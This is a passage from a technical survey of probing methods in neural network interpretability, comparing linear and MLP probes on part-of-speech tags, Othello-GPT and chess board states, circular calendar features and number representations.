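The linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags and the MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.8%, yet on real tagging they scored 97.2% and 97.3%. The MLP's real tagging score alone would raise the concern that the probe had used a memorised list of words and their tags. The linear probe's similar score reduces that concern, though a probe that learns 71% of random tags can also memorise a lot.

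On dependency edges, the bilinear probe scored 82.4% on the random rules, and the MLPs scored 93.0% and 92.0%. The MLP with one hidden layer has negative selectivity because it did better on the random rules than on real syntax. It had still learned a lot of syntax, but remembering one of three rules for a word is easier than finding the word it depends on. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports the same effect in two language models. Selectivity for the length and depth of dependencies was negative throughout the models' training but rose steadily, so its change over time was more informative than its sign. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

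### Which constraints made MLPs selective

Hewitt and Liang tried to make their probes more selective by shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights (weight decay), training on fewer sentences, stopping training early, and applying dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training.

Using a small hidden layer reduced the MLP's accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6%, but reduced its accuracy on part-of-speech tags by only 0.1 points. A small hidden layer represents each word with a few numbers, which is enough to predict 45 tags that follow regular patterns but makes it harder to memorise thousands of arbitrary assignments. The paper gives the size of this layer as ten units in one place and 45 in another. ELMo's representations have 1,024 entries, so even with 45 units the MLP had about 48,000 weights, only slightly more than the linear probe's 46,000.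 It still learned more of the random tags than the linear probe did, so the nonlinearity helps with memorising even when the probes are about the same size.

On dependency edges, weight decay raised the selectivity of the MLP with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and a probe probably needs larger weights to memorize a separate answer for every word than to learn a rule that holds for many words.

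Dropout was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of both tagging MLPs. Part of the reason is that dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, and memorising a word list doesn't look like overfitting because the list also works on the test sentences. A probe with 1,000 hidden units also has room to store each tag redundantly, so losing some activations at random may do little harm. Dropout did raise the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, which is higher than the 7.9 of the setting that Hewitt and Liang picked for its selectivity.

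The linear and MLP tagging probes had nearly equal overall accuracy but made different mistakes. MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns that modify other nouns, as in "rental equipment". Linear probes were better at singular proper nouns that end in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, which MLPs often labelled as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and then combined them. If so, the MLPs made a distinction that ELMo may not have made.

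MLP probes can have high selectivity. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that MLP probes on BERT and Sheared-Llama, a small version of Llama, did much better on five semantic tasks than on control tasks with random labels.

### Word identity and inflection in larger models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* repeated the comparison on models from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B. Inflection was linearly decodable at nearly every depth, and the MLP added almost nothing. The results for lexemes were much less regular. These are accuracies in per cent for English:

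| Model | Linear, middle layer | MLP, middle layer | Linear, last layer | MLP, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 66.5 | 80.8 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| GPT-2 Small | 67.1 | 81.7 | 53.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.0 | 90.1 | 59.9 | 73.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.5 | 82.3 | 77.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6 | 85.7 | 74.9 | 56.8 |

The MLP scored anywhere from 29 points above the linear probe to 45 points below it. Where the MLP scored lower, the information was still present, since the linear probe recovered it. The MLP had only 64 hidden units, far fewer than the number of lexemes, so it could not express everything that the linear probe could. Its training also failed in some cases. Inflection has few enough labels that 64 units could reproduce any linear probe, yet at the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B the MLP scored 67% and the linear probe 91%.

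The MLP's gains are also hard to interpret because the probes differed in more than their nonlinearity. The researchers fitted the linear probe by least squares and the MLP by cross-entropy. With many labels, least squares can fail to detect a label that logistic regression would detect in the same activations. Outlier activations can also interfere with fitting a probe. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the largest gap, has activations of around 8,000 in its middle layers, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

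*Model Internal Sleuthing* attributes much of the MLP's extra accuracy on lexemes to memorisation, because the MLP's selectivity was lower. In the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, for example, the MLP gained 6.1 points on lexemes but 12.8 points on random labels. This shows that the MLP could memorise more, but not that it did so on the real task. Selectivity is also a poor guide here because the two tasks are nearly the same. Both require a separate label for almost every word, and the main difference is that "walk" and "walked" share a lexeme but not a random label. Any probe that identifies words well will do well on both. In Turkish, the MLP was the more selective probe for several models, especially on lexemes.

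### Comparisons that do not depend on the probe

Even when an MLP probe scores higher than a linear one, it often leads to the same conclusions. *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2017) used MLP probes on translation models. Linear probes scored lower overall but showed similar trends, as Qian and colleagues had also found in 2016. One of the paper's main results was that models that take characters as input represent parts of speech better than models that take whole words. For Arabic, probe accuracy was 93.7% on the character models and 80.3% on the word models, a difference much larger than the usual gap between linear and MLP probes on such tasks.

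In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models a written description of someone turning on the spot in a room, such as "turn to the left by 90 degrees", and asked what the person would see at the end. Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers, but were much less accurate at recovering which way the person was facing after it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes images as well as text, accuracy on the final direction rose up to about layer 20 and fell over the last eight layers. Accuracy was lower in Llama-2-7B, which handles only text. MLP probes were more accurate than linear ones on both models, but accuracy was still higher for Qwen and still rose and then fell across its layers.

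The direction a person faces is the running total of their turns, which resets to zero at 360 degrees. If a representation held the turns separately, an MLP could add them up itself, which may be why it scored higher. Comparing layers or models is safer than stating how much any one of them represents, provided the probe helps them all about equally.

That condition does not always hold. With a linear probe, part-of-speech accuracy was 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version of the network. With an MLP probe, the untrained version scored slightly higher, at 97.1% against 97.0%. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest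 that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags, so its higher accuracy doesn't prove that it represents parts of speech better.

### Nonlinear encoding, memorisation or poor training

When an MLP beats a linear probe, the network may store the property in a nonlinear form, the MLP may have memorised the labels of particular words, or the linear probe may be much worse than the best possible linear probe.

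Poor training is the easiest of these to check. A researcher can train the linear probe with a more suitable optimiser and try several strengths of weight decay. On dependency edges, weight decay raised the bilinear probe's accuracy from 89.0% to 91.0%. Better settings also improved the MLPs, but the gap between the best bilinear probe and the best MLP still shrank from 4.9 points under the default settings to 3.7. The kernel version of the syntax probe is a clearer example of a gain from training, since it beat the original even though it can't produce any trees that the original can't.

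In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) trained each probe to predict a grammatical property from any subset of multilingual BERT's 768 activations, with the rest set to zero. With 100 randomly chosen activations, the linear probe removed 35% of the uncertainty about the property, an MLP with one hidden layer 43%, and an MLP with two hidden layers 44%. The second hidden layer also made hardly any difference with other numbers of activations.

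Stańczak and colleagues also retrained a probe, apparently a linear one, for every subset, and it removed 52%. With 500 activations, the retrained probe removed 79%, the shared linear probe 74% and both MLPs 80%. A linear probe could therefore do about as well as the MLPs or better when it didn't have to use the same weights for every subset, so these results don't show that about eight points of the information are nonlinear.

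Testing a probe on unseen words can reveal memorisation. For lexemes, a researcher could train on "walk" and "walked" and test on "walking". If the MLP's lead disappears on unseen words, it had probably memorised the training words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* applied the same idea to properties of short word sequences, such as how probable they are. No test sequence had occurred in training, and the control probes predicted worse than a constant guess.

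The control task has to match the kind of memorisation in question. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested small networks on artificial languages and shuffled whole sequences of labels among the inputs. Its control probes stayed at the baseline, but no probe could predict such labels for new sequences, however much it had memorised. This control therefore cannot detect whether a probe has memorised a label for each word. The paper's comparison of linear and MLP probes is more useful. In one transformer layer, a linear probe scored 96.1% and an MLP scored 96.9%. In networks trained on a different target, the linear probe scored only 56.0%, and the MLP did worse, with 52.5%. This suggests that the linear probe did not fail because it was linear, unless the MLP was also too small or too poorly trained to find the property.

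Varying the amount of training data also helps to separate the explanations. If the linear probe has overfitted, more data should shrink the gap. A gap due to memorisation tends to grow as the training set covers more words, while one due to nonlinear encoding should remain with any amount of data. Results from small training sets are harder to interpret, because an MLP needs data both to learn a nonlinear code and to memorise. When Hewitt and Liang cut the training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 or 400, part-of-speech probes could become more selective with little loss of accuracy, since real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. On dependency edges, accuracy fell considerably, so reducing the training set is not a good way to limit memorisation on every task.

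Even a gap that survives all these checks may come from the probe's own computation. An untrained network helps to detect this, because it has learned no code for the property. Hewitt and Liang ran both kinds of probe on ELMo's word embeddings after passing them through layers with random weights. The last column below is the share of the simpler probe's errors that the MLP avoided. (These are separate runs, so some scores differ slightly from those above.)

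| Task | Network | Linear or bilinear | MLP | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | Random layers | 96.3 | 97.1 | 22% |
| | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 97.3 | 4% |
| | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 97.0 | 12% |
| Dependency edges | Random layers | 79.9 | 86.5 | 33% |
| | ELMo, first layer | 89.7 | 92.5 | 27% |
| | ELMo, second layer | 84.5 | 89.5 | 32% |

The MLP helped no more on ELMo than on random layers for dependency edges, and it helped less for part-of-speech tags. If ELMo had learned to store syntax nonlinearly, one would expect the MLP to help more on ELMo. Hewitt and Liang took the MLP's lead on dependency edges as a sign that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax trees. That may be true, but the same holds for a network that has learned nothing about combining words, so the lead is weak evidence that ELMo learned a nonlinear code in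 training.

The largest reported gaps between linear and nonlinear probes have had less scrutiny. Liu and colleagues tested whether their linear probes failed because ELMo lacked the information or because the probes were too simple. They compared the MLP with a probe of about the same size that ran a small recurrent network over the sentence before applying a linear map. On detecting grammatical errors, the recurrent probe scored 48.9 and the MLP 47.5, so they concluded that the linear probe had only needed more capacity. On identifying the phrase three levels above a word, the recurrent probe scored 85.0 and the MLP 78.8. They concluded that ELMo's representation of a single word lacked some of the necessary information, which the recurrent probe could get from the rest of the sentence.

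The gap on grammatical errors also depends on the model. A linear probe on the larger version of BERT scored 46.5, almost as high as the MLP on ELMo. A linear probe can therefore recover from BERT much of what takes an MLP to recover from ELMo. Liu and colleagues did not try the MLP on an untrained network, so it is unclear whether ELMo stores signs of an error nonlinearly or the MLP computed them from simpler features.

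## Board-state probing: when relabelling replaced a nonlinear probe

A large gap between linear and MLP probes on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on a board game, disappeared when researchers changed the labels instead of the probe. The choice of labels is a well-tested explanation for that gap.

### Black, white and empty

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A single move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc may flip many times in one game.

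Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 activations. Its input is a list of moves, such as D3 and then E3, and its only task is to predict the next one. Its training data contained no boards or rules. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and a second version learned from about 140,000 championship games. *Emergent World Representations* reports that the main version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves were left out of training.

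Whether a move is legal depends on the discs already on the board, so the researchers tested whether the activations contained the board. For each square, they trained a probe to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. These are the probes' error rates at the best layer, in per cent:

| Network | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
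| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Training the network on random games lowered the linear probe's error by only six percentage points but almost eliminated the MLP probe's error. The paper concluded that the board representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

The researchers also used the MLP probe to intervene. They chose a target board that differed from the real one in a single disc, then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported the target:

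new h = h − α × gradient of the probe's cross-entropy on the target

They made these edits at the last move in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise bring back unedited information from earlier ones. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the target board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

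High accuracy, a control on an untrained network and successful interventions made this stronger evidence for a nonlinear code than most probing studies offer. But as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the probe could still have computed part of the board state itself. According to Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted at the time that the probe was computing the colours from simpler, linear features. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the paper, thought that the code was nonlinear.

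### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda found the explanation by studying individual hidden units. One unit in layer 5 responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on the next square along a diagonal, but on alternate moves it responded to the opposite colours. The pattern made sense once Nanda labelled the discs by owner instead of colour. The unit responded when an opponent's disc lay between an empty square and a disc of the player about to move, an arrangement that allows that player to move to the empty square.

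Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on the same network with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player about to move. The linear probe's accuracy was 99.6% at the best layer. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", they report 75.0% for a linear probe and 98.7% for an MLP.

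The paper's untrained baseline doesn't help much in judging this result. It scored 34% to 37%, although always answering "empty" would score about 47%, so something probably went wrong in training that probe.

The linear probe also made intervention simpler. Instead of running gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. These are the average numbers of errors in the network's predicted moves:

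| Edit | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent through the MLP probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding the linear probe's vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Successful edits don't prove that the network relies only on the board. In the second half of a game, it often predicted the correct set of legal moves before the layer where the probe got all 64 squares right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the board still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in this half of the game.

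### Why the turn defeats a linear probe

The effect of the labels follows from a short calculation. For a given square, let

- c be the colour: +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty
- m be the owner: +1 for mine, −1 for yours and 0 for empty
- t be the turn: +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is

Then

c = m × t

For example, if white is about to move and the disc is "yours", then m and t are both −1, so c is +1 and the disc is black. The network can usually compute t from the number of moves, because the players alternate unless one has no legal move and must pass.

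Suppose the network stores a square's owner, m, along one direction and whose turn it is, t, along another. The colour of an occupied square is then the exclusive-or of m and t. A linear probe can't compute this because its weight on m is fixed, and it would have to be positive when black is about to move and negative when white is.

If the data include only black's turns, t is always 1 and c equals m, so the difficulty should vanish. Nanda had tested this by training one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both were nearly perfect in the middle of the game, where Nanda tested them. Their directions were almost exact opposites, and the probe for black's turns worked fairly well on white's turns once Nanda swapped its answers, though less well in the corners. A linear probe can therefore recover black and white, as long as it doesn't have to use the same weights on both players'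 turns.

An MLP can use the same weights on every move. With m and t as its inputs, the two-unit network that solves exclusive-or also gives 0 for empty squares, so two hidden units per square are enough. Nanda guessed that the original MLP probe had learned to combine owner and turn in this way, but did not analyse its weights to check.

The linear probe's 75% is close to what this account predicts. About 47% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of the rest would score 47% + 53%/2, or 73.5%. Recognising empty squares is easy, because a square outside the centre is empty unless its name appears in the list of moves. Even an untrained network preserves much of this information, and a linear probe on one scored 73.3%.

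The original linear probes did somewhat better, at 79.6%, possibly by using information about whose turn it was. The player who has just moved has also just flipped some discs, so they probably own more than half of the discs on the board. A linear probe could guess that player's colour for every occupied square.

The same calculation explains why the control on an untrained network was misleading. An untrained network does not represent who owns each disc, so an MLP probe has no m to multiply by t and does little better than a linear probe. The control showed that training had added information about the board, but it could not show that this information was nonlinear, because the MLP could easily compute colour from owner itself.

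It also suggests why gradient edits through the MLP probe worked despite the awkward labels. At any one position t is fixed, so raising c means raising m on black's turns and lowering it on white's. The gradient would therefore point the right way along the owner direction, and the edits could succeed without revealing that this direction was the same throughout the game.

### How much disc placement predicts

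A predictor can get many squares right without working out any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* measured how many by training predictors on summaries of the moves, then compared their accuracy with that of probes on Othello-GPT. A probe must be more accurate than the best of these predictors to show that the network has worked out some of the flips.

| Input | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
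| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus the most recent moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus who placed each disc and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Activations, linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Activations, linear or MLP probe chosen for each square | 0.89 | 0.98 |

With black and white labels, the linear probe did worse than the predictor that knew who had placed each disc, so its score is not evidence that Othello-GPT tracks flips. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that predictor's score and a perfect score. Othello-GPT had computed nearly all the flips and stored the result linearly.

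The nonlinear probe for black and white recovered only 45% of the gap, but an MLP can do better. The study trained its probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original work used. The original MLP reached 98.3% accuracy, which works out to about 91% of the gap by the same formula. The linear probe for owners did well even with the small training set. An MLP trained on black and white labels also has to learn how owner and turn combine, which seems to take much more data.

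A linear predictor without access to the network also did worse on colours. Its inputs recorded whether the player about to move or the opponent had placed each disc. It scored 0.80 on "mine" and "yours" but 0.76 on black and white. A nonlinear predictor with the same inputs scored about 0.01 higher on "mine" and "yours" and about 0.04 higher on black and white.

The floor depends on which summaries the researcher allows, and a predictor that roughly estimated flips would raise it. But the linear owner probe scores 0.99, so the floor would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

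### Other models and chess

Other Othello models also encode the board linearly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained models of several sizes and found that, in the deeper ones, the board generally became easier to decode linearly at later layers. Hazineh and Zhang report that even a model with one layer and one attention head contained linearly decodable information about the board. Researchers still decode Othello-GPT's board state linearly. For example, *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses the residual stream after layer 5 to study how the network responds to illegal moves.

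Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including much larger ones such as LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all 20 million random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%.

Yuan and Søgaard objected that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a model arranges the squares relative to one another. Instead of repeating the comparison of linear and MLP probes, they looked for a linear map from one model's final representations to another's. They report accuracies of up to 99%, even without specifying which representations belonged together, and regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

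The match between the models' last layers is weaker evidence than has been suggested. These models all predict legal moves almost perfectly, and, as in Lee and Kondor's thought experiment, models with the same outputs should match at the last layer whatever they did in earlier ones. The match shows that the models arrive at similar answers, but a probe for the squares is more direct evidence that they track the board.

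Chess offers a second test, with real games and more kinds of piece. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in 16 million human games written out as text. A linear probe for each square chose among 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. The probes' best accuracy was 99.1% on the smaller model and 99.6% on the larger one, compared with about 75% on untrained networks.

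The chess result shows that a network can learn a linearly decodable representation of the board from human games. The Othello model trained on championship games had given much poorer results, and Karvonen suspected that it had too few games to learn from. The chess dataset was 120 times as large as the main collection of human Othello games.

However, the chess result does not independently test the effect of relabelling. Karvonen followed the Othello work and trained separate probes for white's and black's moves. Within each group, "mine" always means the same colour, so labelling pieces "mine" or "yours" is equivalent to labelling them white or black. A test would need to train a single linear probe to distinguish white from black pieces across both players' moves. If chess models also store pieces by owner, this probe should do much worse.

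Karvonen also deleted pieces from the chess models' internal boards. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece and square from the residual stream. Without the edit, only about 41% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, the share rose to 90% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one. Choosing the strength of the edit separately for each position raised it to about 98%, but this is an upper limit because the search looked for strengths that produced legal moves. The edits had side effects. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the other pawns less distinct, as one might expect if the vector that best detects a piece is not exactly the one the model uses to represent it.

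### Was the board representation nonlinear?

One reading of the Othello results is that the MLP probe's success correctly indicated that the network had computed the board state, but misled researchers into thinking that the network stored it nonlinearly. On this reading, the linear probe failed because researchers had trained it to predict the wrong property.

Nanda and colleagues also consider a looser interpretation, in which whether a representation is linear depends on how the feature is labelled. They imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects, which is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. If a neuron's activation equals r², one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on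 the observer, and say that their results do not contradict the earlier paper.

No single linear probe recovers colour well across both players' turns, so in a narrow sense the network does encode colour nonlinearly. But researchers could call any code linear if they were free to choose any labels. Every activation is a linear representation of itself, and two activations x and y encode their exclusive-or nonlinearly but encode x and y themselves linearly. A new set of labels therefore needs evidence beyond the probe's accuracy.

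Both the rules of Othello and the network's internals support the labels "mine" and "yours". Labelling discs by owner makes the rules the same for both players, so the network can use one set of rules for every turn instead of separate versions for black and white. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. They also found that the network linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the vector for a flipped disc reduced errors in the predicted moves from 1.69 to 0.49.

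In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the activations of hidden units with small decision trees, whose inputs were the owner of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5. The researchers also switched off the units that the trees linked to one pattern of discs. The probability of the move that the pattern made legal fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of cases, compared with 9% of control cases, where a different pattern made the same move legal. They did not test trees with colours as inputs, so the comparison between owner and colour labels is indirect.

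These results favour the first reading for Othello-GPT. A single hidden unit can respond to "mine" on both players' turns but cannot do this for "black", and many units behave as though they read the owner. The gravity example is harder only because it leaves out the rest of the network. If the next layer used r² to calculate the force, that would be a reason to call squared distance the feature.

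Even the owner labels may not be the last word on how the network stores the board. An ordinary linear probe learns 192 separate vectors, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these vectors from shared parts. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label, and computes

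score = r · (Bf)

where B is a matrix whose entries are weighted sums of the activations. After training, r and f are constants, so the score is still linear in the activations. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe, and edits based on it changed the predicted moves almost as intended.

The probe's vectors for the squares also reflected the geometry of the board. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares. Distances along rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in the vectors' similarity. They explained only 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with a random linear code for the same boards, so the match comes partly from the network, not just from the probe's form or the positions that occur in games.

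Lee and colleagues suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. They also argue that low rank alone does not explain the saving in weights, because reducing the ordinary probe to a similar number of weights lowered its accuracy to 85%. But they shrank an already trained probe, and one trained at that size from the start might have done better. They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and owners separately and multiplies them together.

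## Whether models store information in ways linear probes cannot read

Linear probes could decode Othello-GPT's board once researchers chose suitable labels. The case for linear probes depends partly on whether networks also store most other properties in a linearly decodable form.

In the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, every feature is a single direction. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a looser version, in which each feature has its own small subspace and its values can lie along a curve there. Linear probes can work well under either version. They fail if the network stores a property in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover, but claiming that a network does this is much stronger than claiming that a feature is curved.

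### Reading a circle with a linear probe

Suppose a network arranges the days of the week in a circle. Let k be the number of the day, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and let θ = 2πk/7 be its angle. The representation is

h = a cos θ + b sin θ + other features

If a and b have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to everything else, then a·h = cos θ and b·h = sin θ. Two linear probes therefore recover the exact position on the circle. A linear classifier can also name the day. It gives each day j, with angle θⱼ, the score

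cos θⱼ (a·h) + sin θⱼ (b·h) = cos(θ − θⱼ)

which is highest for the correct day.

What a linear probe can read from the circle also depends on the labels. A linear probe that predicts the number k explains only 66% of its variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but six apart in number. A linear probe on these two directions also cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because a straight line can only cut off days that are next to each other. An MLP could do both tasks from the same circle.

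Curvature alone therefore doesn't mean that a nonlinear probe will help. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* tested this on noisy artificial data that lay on spheres. Where the curvature was strongest, kernel and MLP probes did no better than linear ones. Even a classifier given the exact sphere scored within 0.002 AUROC of the linear probe.

### Days of the week in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in real models. They counted a feature as truly multidimensional only if no rotation could split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped the features of sparse autoencoders by direction. They found circles for days of the week and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

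They then tested whether models use the circles, with 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would get right, so having the circles does not guarantee that a model can calculate with them.

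For the intervention, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the top five principal components onto cos θ and sin θ. They moved the representation to another day's point on the circle and set everything else to its average. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. The probe's fit is weak evidence of a circle, because a linear map from five numbers can bring seven points close to almost any arrangement. The circle's appearance in the top two principal components is stronger evidence, because those components do not depend on the labels.

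Engels and colleagues describe their features as linear in that each lies in a small linear subspace, but nonlinear in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Their results contradict the claim that every feature is a single direction, but the researchers used a linear probe to read the circular features.

Researchers have also tested whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle also recorded the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts but found them small. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Moving the representation halfway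 to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change along a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved representations around the circle at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states. Part of this pattern comes from the output words for the days, which are discrete, and a concept with only seven values is a poor test of continuity. Whether the representation is continuous or discrete matters little for probing, because a linear classifier can separate seven days arranged around a circle in either case.

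### Counts and numbers

Some curved features are hard to notice because linear probes work so well on them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters already in the line. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted this count with an R² of 0.985. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, that R² would correspond to a typical error of about five characters.

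Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's representations for each of the 150 counts and found that the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Replacing the activations in just those six dimensions with the averages for another count changed where the model put the line break. The linear probe still succeeded because one weighted sum of the activations rises steadily along the curve, much as height rises along a spiral staircase.

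Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. On a straight line, 150 different counts would have to be very close together or spread over a very wide range of activations. A curve also lets an attention head rotate the count and compare it with the width of the text line. With a single dimension, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product has no natural threshold at the end of the text line.

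Two papers on numbers appear to contradict each other, and this disagreement also depends on labels. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) compared linear probes with MLPs that had 256 hidden units. The MLPs had no clear advantage in squared error, so the paper concluded that the encoding was linear or nearly so. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They probed the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999 in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tested each probe on integers excluded from its training data. Linear regression rarely gave the exact integer, but a probe based on sine waves was almost always right on nearly every model. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings do not follow the wave pattern.

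The sinusoidal probe gives each integer i the score

(W_out sᵢ) · (W_in h)

where sᵢ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of i. After training, everything except h is constant, so every score is a weighted sum of the activations. This is a linear probe. It does better than regression because it chooses among 1,000 integers and uses waves to relate their scores, which lets it generalise to unseen ones.

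The studies also use different standards of success. A regression with an R² of 0.999 would look excellent by squared error, but its typical error on these integers would be about nine, and rounding its output would give the right integer only about 4% of the time. The studies are therefore compatible, since a single direction gives a number's approximate size and several directions together give its exact value. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that sinusoidal probes also work on later layers, across six models.

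### Two features on one axis

A small text classifier, built in 2026 as a puzzle for students, contains a feature that linear probes cannot read. The classifier detects eight properties of a sentence, such as whether it mentions food or whether it mentions a country, with more than 95% accuracy. Logistic regression on the 64 activations of one hidden layer had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties but only 0.487 for countries. A small MLP reached 0.987 for countries.

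The classifier stores food and countries on the same axis. The sign of the projection onto the axis indicates food, and its distance from zero indicates a country. In simplified form, the positions are:

| Position | Food | Country |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no | no |
| −1 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |

A linear probe can detect food with a threshold at zero, but to detect countries it has to pick out the middle of the range, and its AUROC on these four positions is exactly 0.5. Squaring the projection fixes this, and in the real classifier the square alone gave an AUROC of 0.976. Two ReLU units could also read the feature, one responding above 1.5 and the other below −1.5, so the next layer can easily use information that no linear probe can read.

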